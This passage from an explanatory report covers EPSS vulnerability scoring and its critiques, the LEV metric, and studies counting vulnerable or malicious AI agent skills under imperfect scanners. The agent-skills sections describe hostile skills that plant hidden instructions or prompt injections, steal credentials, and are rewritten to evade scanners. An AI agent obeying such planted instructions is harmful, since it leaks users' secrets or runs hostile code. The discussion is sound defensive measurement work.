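Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* applied these measures to about 239,000 CVEs. Under the rule "patch everything at CVSS 7 or above", effort was 50.7%, coverage was 74.6% and efficiency was about 6%. A defender would patch about 121,000 flaws, of which about 7,000 had recorded attacks in the following month. With an EPSS threshold chosen to give roughly the same coverage, effort fell to 6% and efficiency rose to 47%. The defender would patch about 14,000 flaws, including about as many exploited ones as under the CVSS rule.

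A coverage of 74.6% sounds good for the CVSS rule until we ask what picking at random would achieve. Someone who patches half of all flaws at random will, on average, patch half of the exploited ones. Random choice therefore gives a coverage equal to the effort, and dividing coverage by effort shows how much better a rule does:

CVSS 7 or above: 74.6 ÷ 50.7 = 1.5

EPSS version 4: 74.6 ÷ 6 = 12

The same ratio works for the rules that Jacobs and colleagues tried on the December 2022 data:

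| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency | Coverage ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs no account | 70% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 1.3 |
| CVSS 9.1 or above | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% | 2.2 |
| EPSS version 3, same effort | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% | 6 |
| EPSS version 3, 0.36 or above | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% | 19 |
| Listed in KEV | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% | 12 |

The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the effort, because coverage can't exceed 100%. At 15% effort the maximum is 6.7, so EPSS was already close to it. A rule that selects very few flaws can also get a high ratio while missing nearly everything, as the KEV row shows, so the ratio is best for comparing rules with similar coverage or similar effort.

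These percentages are shares of all CVEs in the world, but a company only has to patch the products it owns, and the flaws in those may be easier or harder to rank. A CVE also counts as exploited if it was used to attack anyone. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of EPSS data by the security research firm Cyentia, found that half of all exploited CVEs never showed up in more than 0.02% of organizations. Fewer than 5% reached more than one organization in ten. Patching an exploited flaw therefore usually removes only a small risk to the company, though it seldom knows in advance which flaws would have been used against it.

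### New versions move the scores

The first version of EPSS, released in 2021, used 16 facts about each flaw, fitted in a spreadsheet, to forecast exploitation during the flaw's first year. Version 2 used machine learning and more than 1,000 facts. It also shortened the forecast window to 30 days, because most companies decide what to patch about once a month.

Version 4, released in March 2025, widened the definition of an exploited flaw. The developers added activity from malware and from detection software on individual machines, and were then recording attacks on about 12,000 CVEs a month. Empirical Security's *EPSS* explains that this changed the scores, because a calibrated probability depends on which events count as exploitation. A company that patched everything above a certain score in version 3 had a different amount of work with the same threshold in version 4, even though its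 software hadn't changed. A chart of average EPSS scores over time would also show a jump when the version changed.

Version 5 followed in June 2026. Empirical Security refined the calibration, improved the detection of published exploit code and now scores more than 318,000 CVEs. On data from 4 May 2026, version 5 had a ranking score of 0.633, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.514 for version 4.

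The announcement doesn't name the measure, but its description fits the area under the precision-recall curve, which Jacobs and colleagues used. This measure averages the efficiency at each level of coverage, taking flaws in order from the highest score to the lowest. On the December 2022 data, version 3 scored 0.779 and CVSS scored 0.051, barely above the score of about 0.04 expected from a random order.

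The drop from version 3's 0.779 to version 5's 0.633 doesn't show that EPSS got worse, because the two tests used different months and different definitions of exploitation. Version 5 also tries to predict malware activity, which may be harder. Only the comparison between versions 4 and 5 used the same data.

### Exploited flaws with low scores

Outside research has been less favorable. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly "Patch Tuesday" releases between April and July 2024. It used CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, an academic score based on a flaw's description and on how often attackers have exploited the same product before. The four systems agreed about as much as they would by chance, and only five flaws ranked in the top 100 of all four.

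We should want some of that disagreement, because the systems serve different purposes and a flaw can properly rank high on one and low on another. The researchers' method also made agreement hard to find. They split both the CVSS and EPSS scales into ten equal bands, although most CVSS scores are in the upper half of the scale and most EPSS scores are close to zero.

The results are more troubling for the 13 of the 600 flaws that were listed in KEV as exploited. CVSS scored 12 of them at 7 or higher. EPSS scored nine below 0.1 and only one above 0.7, and had not yet scored the other three.

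Koscinski and colleagues then looked at all 1,226 entries in KEV at the time and found the highest EPSS score each had reached before CISA listed it. They used the scores from the start of each month between May 2021 and December 2024.

| Highest EPSS score before listing | Share of KEV entries |
|---|---|
| No score at all | 22.4% |
| 0.5 or above | 19.9% |
| 0.9 or above | 8.3% |

They conclude that EPSS "may not be a reliable predictor" of exploitation.

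Parla reached a similar conclusion from the 250 flaws that CISA added to KEV between March 2023 and July 2024, when version 3 was in use. Just before CISA listed them, more than two thirds had EPSS scores below 0.36, the threshold that best balanced coverage and efficiency in the version 3 test. Parla looked more closely at the 90 flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more. Of the 57 that dated from 2023 or later, 42 had low EPSS scores until the listing, mostly in single-digit percentages. Another six were at around 36% and jumped the day after the listing. The jumps aren't surprising, because a KEV listing is one of the 1,477 facts that go into the model.

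A calibrated forecast can give a low probability to something that ends up happening, which answers part of this objection. If 10,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 200 of them, and all 200 will have had a score of 0.02. A forecaster could have scored those 200 higher only with information that set them apart from the other 9,800.

Both studies also start from exploited flaws, so they can't count false alarms. A system that gave every flaw a score of 1.0 would pass their tests perfectly. In the Patch Tuesday data, CVSS's top three bands held 12 of the 13 exploited flaws, but they also held more than half of all 600 flaws, so its coverage was less than 1.9 times its effort. EPSS's top three occupied bands held only four flaws, one of them exploited, for a ratio of about 11.5. One exploited flaw is far too few to show that EPSS did better, but data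 that seem to favour CVSS look quite different once we count the flaws that nobody exploited.

The 22.4% without a score also needs careful interpretation, because EPSS can't score a flaw before its CVE is public, and attackers often use flaws before then. Parla found that four of the 57 newer flaws entered KEV on the day of disclosure. The monthly snapshots also leave out some scores. A CVE published on 5 March and listed by CISA on 25 March would have had EPSS scores in between, but none on the first of a month.

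KEV may not be a fair test of EPSS. CISA's staff add a flaw to KEV when they find the evidence convincing, and they generally leave it there. In December 2022, the EPSS sensors recorded exploitation attempts against only 53% of the flaws then in KEV, so a perfect forecast of that month's sensor data would have given nearly half of KEV a score of zero. Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?*, written by an EPSS developer, gives much the same explanation and adds that the low-scoring flaws are more likely to require local access, which network sensors rarely detect.

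Still, these replies don't refute Parla's main finding. A threshold of 0.36 caught 68% of exploited flaws in the developers' own test, but it would have caught less than a third in Parla's sample. The age of the flaws probably explains much of the difference. Nearly all the flaws from 2022 or earlier that Parla studied closely had high scores before CISA listed them, but EPSS did badly on the newer ones.

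The developers' test consists mostly of flaws that attackers had already tried to exploit. Attackers tried almost 8,000 CVEs in December 2022, about two thirds of all the CVEs that the sensors had seen them try in six and a half years. Many of those 8,000 must have been under attack for months or years, including during the period the model was trained on. Cyentia likewise reports that 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old. Knowing that attackers will keep using a flaw next month is useful, but the 68% coverage figure doesn't measure advance warning of flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which a defender may be hoping for. A separate coverage figure for flaws exploited for the first time would show how good that warning is.

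### Whose attacks the sensors see

Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the critique of CVSS's arithmetic and was a member of FIRST's special interest group for EPSS, raised a different objection in a post about version 2 (CERT/CC, 2022). He argued that "exploited in the wild" was misleading because in practice it meant that an intrusion detection system had recognized an attempt, over the network, against a customer of one of two companies that shared their data.

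An intrusion detection system of this kind can only recognize an attack if somebody has written a signature for it, a pattern that identifies the attack. CERT/CC estimated that about 10% of CVEs have a signature. The other 90% would have been labeled "not exploited" even if attackers had used them. The companies write signatures for the flaws they expect attackers to use, which reduces the problem, but the "not exploited" labels in the training data still include both flaws that nobody attacked and flaws that nobody was monitoring.

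Calibration can't show how many attacks the sensors miss, because the developers check the forecasts against the same sort of sensor records that they train on. If the sensors miss half the attacks on some kind of device, the model will learn to give those flaws half their true probability of exploitation, and the calibration plot will still look perfect.

CERT/CC also questioned whether the sensors' owners resemble the organizations that use EPSS. It guessed that the owners were mostly mid-sized, English-speaking, North American businesses with ordinary office computers. It also noted that EPSS gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices. CERT/CC advised organizations to check EPSS against attacks in their own environment before relying on it, and said that EPSS suited mature patching teams much better than, for example, hospitals protecting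 medical equipment.

A recent study of a power grid runs into this problem. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian network that attackers struck in 2015. EPSS gave very low scores to the flaws in substation equipment. Hellsten and colleagues explain this by saying that criminals can't easily make money from such devices, which may be true. But Jacobs and colleagues say that their sensors mostly sit at the public edge of networks and are poorly suited to detecting attacks on industrial systems. The low scores fit either explanation, and the EPSS data can't tell us which one is right. (Some of the power-grid researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which owns one of the other systems in the comparison.)

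A vulnerability can also be labeled as exploited when no criminal has attacked it, because the sensors can't always distinguish criminals from researchers who send the same test attack to thousands of machines. Jacobs and colleagues believe researchers account for little of the activity, but say they have no reliable way to estimate the share.

Later versions address some of the criticism. Version 3 doubled the number of data sources, and version 4 added detections from inside machines as well as from the network. CERT/CC also complained that members of the special interest group generally couldn't see the code or the data. Koscinski and colleagues describe both as still unpublished in 2025. Outsiders can download every past score, which made Koscinski's and Parla's studies possible, but they can't rerun the model or inspect the attack records.

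Most of the favourable performance figures come from people with a stake in the result. Jay Jacobs co-created EPSS and co-founded Empirical Security, which trains the model, gives away the daily scores, and sells hourly updates, support and other prediction products. Nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison that gave version 5 its 0.633, though the company's figures may well be accurate and the version 3 paper is unusually open about its limits. CERT/CC's 2022 concern that the free scores could end if a few key people changed their minds still applies.

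### Adding up probabilities

Because EPSS scores are probabilities, we can add them, which we can't sensibly do with CVSS scores. The sum is the expected number of exploited flaws. Suppose a company's software has 200 flaws with a score of 0.01, 20 with a score of 0.1 and two with a score of 0.9:

200 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 5.8

We should expect about six of the 222 flaws to be exploited in the next 30 days, including about two from the group with the lowest scores, though we can't tell which two from the sum. We can add the scores even if the attacks are related, for example because one criminal group uses several of the flaws together. But the scores must be calibrated for the kind of flaws being added.

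Calculating the chance that attackers exploit at least one of several flaws is riskier. The usual method multiplies the chances that each flaw goes unexploited and subtracts the result from one, which assumes that the attacks are independent. Jacobs and colleagues suggest using EPSS this way to estimate the chance that at least one flaw on a particular server will be exploited, but the result would be the chance that someone attacks one of those flaws anywhere, not on that server specifically.

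In May 2025, NIST published a proposal to apply the same multiplication to the past. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, wanted to estimate the probability that a flaw has already been exploited, partly to find out how many flaws are missing from lists such as KEV. (Spring is the author of the CERT/CC post.) Their metric, LEV, takes the EPSS score at the start of every 30-day window since the flaw first received one:

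LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the score for the first window, p₂ is the score for the next, and so on, with the last score reduced if its window is shorter than 30 days. One of their examples is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin. Over 20 windows its EPSS score was usually around 0.05 and never rose above 0.16, but its LEV came to 0.70 because the small chances accumulated.

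Mell and Spring describe LEV as a lower bound. They argue that EPSS ignores past exploitation, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. EPSS's developers left past attacks out of the main inputs because they found that including them made the model give low scores to every flaw without a record of attacks. However, version 3 does take into account whether a flaw is in KEV.

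Attackers tend to return to the same flaws, which can make LEV too high. Imagine 100 flaws for which the model has identical data. Attackers exploit the same ten every month and never exploit the other 90. The correct score for each flaw is 0.10, which is perfectly calibrated every month. After a year, LEV gives each flaw a 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, probability of having been exploited, so we would expect 72 of the 100 to have been exploited. Only ten have been, so LEV can't be a lower bound.

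Something like this seems to happen with real data. Mell and Spring added up LEV for all 273,979 CVEs and got an expected 39,925 with observed exploitation, or 14.6%. Cyentia found that the sensors have detected exploitation of about 6% of CVEs. Mell and Spring warn that their older data contain more errors, and inaccurate scores from versions 1 and 2 may explain some of the excess. Missing scores in the old data can't explain it, because they make LEV smaller.

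Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV*, an online guide for practitioners, also rejects the independence assumption. It objects to a faster-reacting variant of the formula too, which divides each 30-day score by 30 to get a daily probability. The division works for small scores but understates large ones. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.03 a day, which gives only a 60% chance over 30 days.

The guide objects most strongly to how Mell and Spring suggest combining the measures. For each flaw, they would take the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV probability, and 1.0 if the flaw is in KEV. The guide replies that past exploitation doesn't guarantee exploitation in the next 30 days. Mell and Spring say their combined number serves a broader goal, which includes fixing flaws that attackers used in the past. That goal is sensible, but the combined number is not the probability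 of any specific event, so adding it up across flaws would not give an expected number of attacks.

NIST's paper on LEV acknowledges the lack of testing. LEV's margin of error is unknown, and NIST asked companies for attack data to measure it. The paper also says that LEV can't replace KEV. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 would include no more than 60% of the flaws in KEV. For now, LEV is more useful for suggesting which flaws CISA should investigate than for estimating how many have been exploited.

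### Is one vulnerability in 40 ever exploited?

Empirical Security's press release for version 5 (2026) says that "Only about 1 in 40 published vulnerabilities is ever exploited in the wild", or 2.5%. The version 3 paper had already counted 6.4% by the end of 2022. The number of vulnerabilities that have ever been exploited can't fall, and new CVEs could have lowered the percentage, but not to 2.5%. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation*, which describes one of the company's commercial products, mentions telemetry on more than 18,000 exploited CVEs. That is 5.7% of 318,000, or about 1 in 18.

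The error probably comes from the next sentence of the press release, which says that a random guess would score around 0.025 on the test of version 5. If the test measures the area under the precision-recall curve, as it appears to, a random order scores the share of flaws exploited during the test, because its efficiency equals that share at every level of coverage. So 0.025 is almost certainly the proportion of CVEs with recorded attacks in one test window, or about 8,000 CVEs. The company's post about version 5 gives the 0.025 but doesn't make the claim about "ever".

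Even as a monthly rate, 2.5% is a little low. The December 2022 figure was 4.2%, and the 12,000 CVEs a month reported for version 4 would be 3.8% of 318,000. Neither announcement gives the length of the test window or lists the contributing sensors, so readers can't tell whether attackers became more selective or the developers counted differently.

The share of flaws that attackers eventually use is more than double the "1 in 40" figure. To interpret that figure, readers need to know what period it covers and that it counts only observed exploitation.

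## Counting vulnerable agent skills: definitions, denominators and scanner errors

EPSS has a ready-made population to score, because every CVE has its own record. Agent skills have no equivalent, so measuring what share of them is vulnerable means deciding what counts as a skill and as a vulnerability, then checking tens of thousands of packages, too many for anyone to read. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Skills in the Wild* and arrived at the widely cited figure of 26.1%.

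### From 42,447 skills to 8,126

In December 2025, about two months after skills arrived in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, Liu and colleagues downloaded 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, skills that weren't in English, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, and 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared.

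The first round of checks was deliberately broad. One program searched for text patterns, such as code that sends data to a web address, reads environment variables (settings that often hold passwords) or asks for administrator rights. Another, LLM Guard, looked for disguised text, exposed secrets and attempts to manipulate the model. Together they flagged 12,847 candidates, 41% of the skills.

The researchers then gave the full contents of each candidate to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked whether the skill was vulnerable. Confirming a finding required a confidence of 0.6, but overturning one from the pattern search required 0.8, so the rules favoured keeping alerts. This left 8,126 vulnerable skills, or 26.1% of those analysed. Including another 1,203 that were classed as uncertain would have raised the rate to about 30%.

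The model's verdicts were also sometimes inconsistent. They matched 94.5% of the time across three identical runs and 91% of the time across three wordings of the question.

### Malware, carelessness and risky habits

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for three things that their method can't reliably tell apart: code meant to harm users, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it. They defined 14 patterns, gave each a severity, and rated each skill by its most severe pattern.

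| Severity | Patterns | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| High | Overriding the user's limits; hidden instructions; instructions to send data out; collecting secrets from environment variables; leaking the conversation; reading stored credentials; downloading and running outside scripts; disguised code | 1,619 (5.2%) |
| Medium | Subtly steering the agent's decisions; sending data to a fixed outside address; searching for sensitive files; running with administrator rights | 2,522 (8.1%) |
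| Low | Asking for more permissions than the task needs; not fixing the version of outside software | 3,985 (12.8%) |

Nearly half of the "vulnerable" skills have only low-severity patterns. For example, a skill might ask for Pillow, an image library, without naming a version. The computer then installs the current version, even if an attacker has tampered with it. This is a real weakness, but a lot of ordinary software has it too. Prompt injection, the threat most specific to agents, turned up in only 0.7% of skills.

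The high-severity group is also mixed. Liu and colleagues describe it as "likely malicious", but some of their examples from real skills look like normal programming. Their example of credential access is a function that reads the user's access token for an online service from a file. Their example of running an outside script is a set of instructions for installing act, a developer tool, straight from its public repository. A careful reviewer might object to both, but neither suggests that the skill's author meant harm. Two researchers agreed on the severity levels, but they rated the 14 patterns before seeing any skills.

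When the team reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23. That is 0.07% of all the skills, and it's a minimum, because they didn't review the rest in the same way. They also report running 25 high-confidence cases in isolation. Of these, 18 did what the scan predicted, four were inconclusive and three were legitimate security tools. (The paper's ethics statement says that the researchers ran no potentially malicious skills, so it isn't clear how much weight this trial can bear.)

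Security-testing skills are a recurring problem for scanners because they often need to read credentials and search for sensitive files. The pipeline flagged 67.4% of them, but about two thirds of the 60 flagged skills that were manually reviewed looked legitimate.

### Correcting for the scanner's mistakes

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The standard solution, published by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen in 1978, needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test finds, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it correctly clears. The rate that the test reports mixes real cases with false alarms:

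reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To measure the pipeline's error rates, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and judged 63 of them vulnerable. The pipeline missed 11 of the 63 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137.

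sensitivity = 52 ÷ 63 = 0.8254

specificity = 129 ÷ 137 = 0.9416

true rate = (0.2610 + 0.9416 − 1) ÷ (0.8254 + 0.9416 − 1) = 0.264

The correction raises the estimate from 26.1% to 26.4%. Liu and colleagues get 26.5% because they round the inputs first. The change is small because the two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel. At these rates, the pipeline would miss about 1,436 vulnerable skills and wrongly flag about 1,338 others. If only 5% of skills were vulnerable, the same pipeline would flag almost 10%, because there would be far more harmless skills to flag wrongly and far fewer vulnerable ones to miss.

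Two hundred skills is a small sample. The standard error of the correction gives a range of roughly 21% to 31%, a little wider than the paper's 23% to 30%.

The sample also contained more flagged skills than a random draw would have, which makes sensitivity look better than it is, since the missed cases are all among the unflagged skills. The paper's reweighting doesn't fix this, because it gives every vulnerable skill the same weight whether or not the pipeline found it. A safer method treats the two groups separately. In the sample, 52 of the 60 flagged skills were vulnerable, and so were 11 of the 140 unflagged ones:

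0.261 × 52 ÷ 60 + 0.739 × 11 ÷ 140 = 0.284

Either way, the estimated share of vulnerable skills stays between 26% and 29%. The people who labelled the sample used the same 14 patterns as the pipeline, so the correction estimates how often a careful reader would find one of those patterns. It doesn't show whether an unpinned image library should count as a vulnerability. Counting only high-severity patterns cuts the figure to a fifth of its size, a far bigger change than any adjustment for scanner error.

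### Scanners that rarely agree

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 296,389 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and had 238,180 after removing duplicates. The share of skills that failed a scan ranged from 3.8% with the Socket scanner on Skills.sh to 41.9% with OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub.

Part of that gap may come from the marketplaces, since about 44% of ClawHub skills include a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere, and scripts give a scanner more to object to. A fairer comparison uses the 27,111 Skills.sh skills that five scanners all checked. How many of them are "malicious" depends on how many scanners have to agree:

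| Scanners that must flag the skill | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least two | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least four | 201 | 0.7% |
| All five | 33 | 0.12% |

A study of ClawHub suggests that the five scanners measure different things, so a skill that only some of them flag may still be a real problem.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal, which pools the results of about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 7.8%. A scanner that searches for dangerous code patterns flagged 6.6%. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that also considers what the instructions would let an agent do, flagged 48.7%. More than half of all skills had at least one flag, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one scanner. Only 0.69% of all skills were flagged by all three. Agreement between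 any two scanners, corrected for chance, was at most 0.082, where 1 is perfect.

VirusTotal and SkillSpector tend to flag different kinds of skills. ClawHub's automated review uses a language model to weigh the scanner results and other evidence. Of the 206 skills it classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of those it classified as "suspicious", VirusTotal had flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. Antivirus engines recognise harmful files, while SkillSpector flags broad powers and poor disclosure. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, but the review classified it as clean because the skill discloses what it does.

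Requiring all the scanners to agree would therefore exclude many of the strongest malware cases along with the false alarms. Counting every skill that any scanner flagged would put the meeting-notes skill in the same total as one that steals passwords. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, decline to estimate how many skills are malicious. They have a stake in describing the disagreement as specialisation rather than error, but the split between VirusTotal and SkillSpector is too large to be random. However, the review used the scanners' results as input, so its verdict isn't an independent check on them.

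### The 0.52% that stayed suspicious

Holzbauer and colleagues thought many alerts were false because scanners read a skill in isolation. A skill that logs in to other machines looks alarming by itself but reasonable in a project for managing servers. So they checked flagged skills against the GitHub repositories, or project folders, that contained them.

They began with skills that two tools had flagged: Cisco's scanner, at its high or critical level, and their own analyser, built on the language model GPT-5.3. They left out ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub repository to compare, and drew 3,000 pairs of a skill and a repository. They copied the repository for 2,887 of these pairs. A language model then read parts of each repository and rated how well the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious. Of the 2,887 pairs, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

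The abstract's statement that "only 0.52% remain suspicious" refers to the 2,887 pairs, all of which had already failed two scans. A reader could easily take the figure as a share of the 238,180 skills, but we can't convert it into one because the check never covered skills that only one tool had flagged, and a skill copied into several repositories can appear in several pairs.

A skill remained suspicious only if it matched the repository's code, the repository looked suspicious, and it wasn't a security tool. If somebody slipped a password-stealing skill into an innocent project, the rule would clear it because the repository looked fine. The rule would also clear a skill that had nothing to do with its repository, even though we might expect such a mismatch after a break-in. The language model read at most three files of code per repository, and at most 100 lines of each. Holzbauer and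 colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker could build a repository that passes.

Two researchers also reviewed a random sample of 20 flagged repositories by hand. They judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. This is decent evidence that most of the alerts were false, but a sample of 18 is too small to establish a rate near 0.5%. If 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would contain only benign ones about 5% of the time (0.85^18). The reviewers relied on the visible code and documentation, so they could have missed the same hidden attacks as the model. The two missing repositories might have disappeared because something was wrong with them.

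### Counting skills or counting repositories

On Skills.sh, 12,004 of 62,219 skills (19.3%) were flagged by at least one scanner. If one flagged skill is enough to count a whole repository as malicious, the same alerts put 3,878 of 8,451 repositories (45.9%) in that category.

Repositories with more skills are more likely to have at least one flagged. If each skill had an independent 19.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag would be 19.3% for a repository with one skill and 66% (1 − 0.807^5) for a repository with five. Real flags probably cluster, since one author tends to write all the skills in a repository in the same way, but clustering would only weaken this effect, not eliminate it.

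The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Among skills with more than 1,000 installations, scanners flagged 16.2%, slightly less than the overall rate, so popular skills look a little safer. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installations, the rate was 61.4%, so popular repositories look much more dangerous. The first figure is relevant to a user who installs one skill, and the second to someone who copies an entire repository. Neither is the chance that a typical installation is risky. Calculating that would require weighting each skill by how many people install it.

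### What an alert means when few skills are malicious

To know whether to believe a scanner's alerts, we need to test it on skills already known to be malicious or benign. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 80 malicious skills and 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones.

In the test, 73 of Cisco's 106 alerts were correct, or 69%. But 57% of the test skills were malicious, which would be an extraordinary rate for a marketplace. If 1% of a marketplace's 10,000 skills were malicious, a scanner with the same error rates would catch 91 of the 100 malicious skills and also flag 5,445 harmless ones. Only one alert in 61 would be correct. One in 100 skills picked at random would be malicious, so an alert adds very little information.

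The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other tools in the test:

| Tool | Malicious caught, of 80 | Benign flagged, of 60 | Correct alerts if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 73 | 33 | 1.6% |
| Cisco with a language model | 68 | 40 | 1.3% |
| YARA, a pattern matcher | 73 | 49 | 1.1% |
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 1.1% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | 68 | 5 | 9.3% |

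The system built by Truong-Le and colleagues does much better because it also runs each skill in an isolated sandbox and records what happens. Giving its language model these records along with the skill's contents raised the number of malicious skills caught from 54 to 63 and cut false alarms from 21 to 5. Adding pattern matches raised the number caught to 68. If 1% of skills were malicious, about ten of every eleven alerts would still be false alarms.

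Measured rates of malicious skills fall both below and above 1%. One research collection has 157 confirmed malicious skills from a pool of 98,380, or 0.16%. ClawHub's automated review classified 0.3% of its skills as malicious. An audit by the security company Koi Research, which Koc and colleagues cite, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. About 18% of the Cisco scanner's alerts would be correct at a base rate of 12%, but only about one in 380 at 0.16%. A marketplace's base rate could move between those extremes within months as attackers upload many malicious skills and moderators remove them, so the share of correct alerts could change that much even if the scanner stayed the same.

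### Error rates that don't carry over

These calculations assume that a scanner makes mistakes as often on a marketplace as in a test, which is doubtful. If Cisco's scanner flags 55% of benign skills and 91% of malicious ones, it must flag at least 55% of any mix of the two. But when Holzbauer and colleagues ran it on marketplaces, it flagged 14% of skills on Skills.sh and 17% on ClawHub.

The settings may be part of the explanation. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if it triggered a single alert of any severity. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted only high and critical alerts and gave Cisco's scanner only the main instruction file. Under those conditions, it flagged 1.1% of benign skills and only 2.5% of malicious ones. A survey therefore can't correct its results using a single accuracy figure for the scanner.

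Two thirds of the benign skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' collection came from a public list that nobody had checked for security, so some of the 33 alerts counted as false alarms could have been correct.

Wang, Liu and colleagues studied the problem by combining 13 public datasets. Removing duplicates cut the number of malicious records from 8,414 to 7,539, and 34 skills were labeled both malicious and benign. The researchers then trained a simple classifier that judges a skill by its words. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when tested on a random sample held out from all the sources combined. When tested on sources left out of training, it wrongly flagged 62.4% of benign skills, though it still caught 95.6% of malicious ones.

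The classifier had apparently learned what benign skills look like in its training datasets, and it flagged unfamiliar styles as malicious. One source accounted for 293 of the 340 false alarms. A developer who tested the tool only on familiar sources would have expected about a seventh of the false alarms it produced on new sources.

Using borrowed error rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction can give impossible results. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two experts label 180 ClawHub skills according to whether each deserved human review, then compared the labels with the results of the site's scanners. VirusTotal flagged only 25.1% of the skills that deserved review and 15.5% of those that didn't. Across the whole marketplace, it flagged just under 8% of skills. That is below its false alarm rate among the labeled skills, so the correction puts the share of marketplace skills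 that deserve review at about −80%.

The language-model scanner's results from the same audit give a more believable figure of about 40%, but that doesn't make the error rates any more transferable. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276 whose files exactly matched an archive from March, out of 61,990 that all three scanners had checked. Xiong and Zhang limit their error rates to that pool. A negative prevalence at least shows that the error rates don't fit the population, but most bad corrections produce a number between 0 and 100%, which doesn't reveal the mismatch.

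### Why the counts may be too low

So far most of the errors have made skills look more dangerous than they are. Some push the other way, especially for deliberate attacks.

Liu and colleagues could not scan 7,353 skills, or 17.3% of their original collection, because the skills had disappeared. People delete repositories for many reasons, but marketplaces also remove malware. Even if half of the missing skills had been vulnerable, the overall vulnerability rate would rise only from 26.1% to about 31%. The count of confirmed malicious skills could change much more. If 1% of the missing skills were malicious, they would add about 74 to the 23 that the team identified.

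Scanners also miss problems in skills they do read. In the hand-labelled sample, Liu and colleagues' pipeline missed five skills that assembled a web address from pieces, four that described something harmful in innocent language, and two whose harmful code ran only under certain conditions. These counts include only the misses that a human reader noticed. If the readers and the pipeline both overlook an attack, the "benign" verdict counts as correct and the pipeline looks more accurate. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, the experts thought that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged still deserved review.

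A scan may leave out the most dangerous part of a skill. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) scanned the instruction files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75%. They didn't download the accompanying scripts, where they expect most malicious code to be, so they call the figure a lower bound on risky content. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, so the figure isn't a lower bound on malicious skills. The researchers also chose their threshold partly by looking at how real skills scored, so the 1.75% partly reflects that choice. In a separate test with planted attacks, the system caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files or damaged permissions, because the commands looked like ordinary cleanup.

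Attackers can also run a public scanner on a malicious skill and rewrite it until the alerts stop. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite research on instructions hidden in images, and on groups of skills that look harmless individually but do damage together. Running a skill in a sandbox helps with some of this, but Truong-Le and colleagues ran trials of at most five minutes, which can't show what a skill will do next month.

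Some risks lie outside the skill itself. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to GitHub repositories instead of storing their own copies. If a repository's owner changes their username, somebody else may be able to register the old name and put new content at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed to this kind of takeover, one of them with 2,032 downloads, and registered the abandoned names themselves to keep attackers out. A scanner that reads only a skill's contents can't detect the problem, because the contents stay harmless until somebody takes over the address.

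## What attack success rates in agent benchmarks measure

A scanner can flag what a skill contains, but researchers have to run an agent to find out whether it would act on those contents. In agent benchmarks, they give the agent ordinary tasks, plant hostile instructions where it will read them, and publish the share of attacks that succeed.

### The parts of a benchmark

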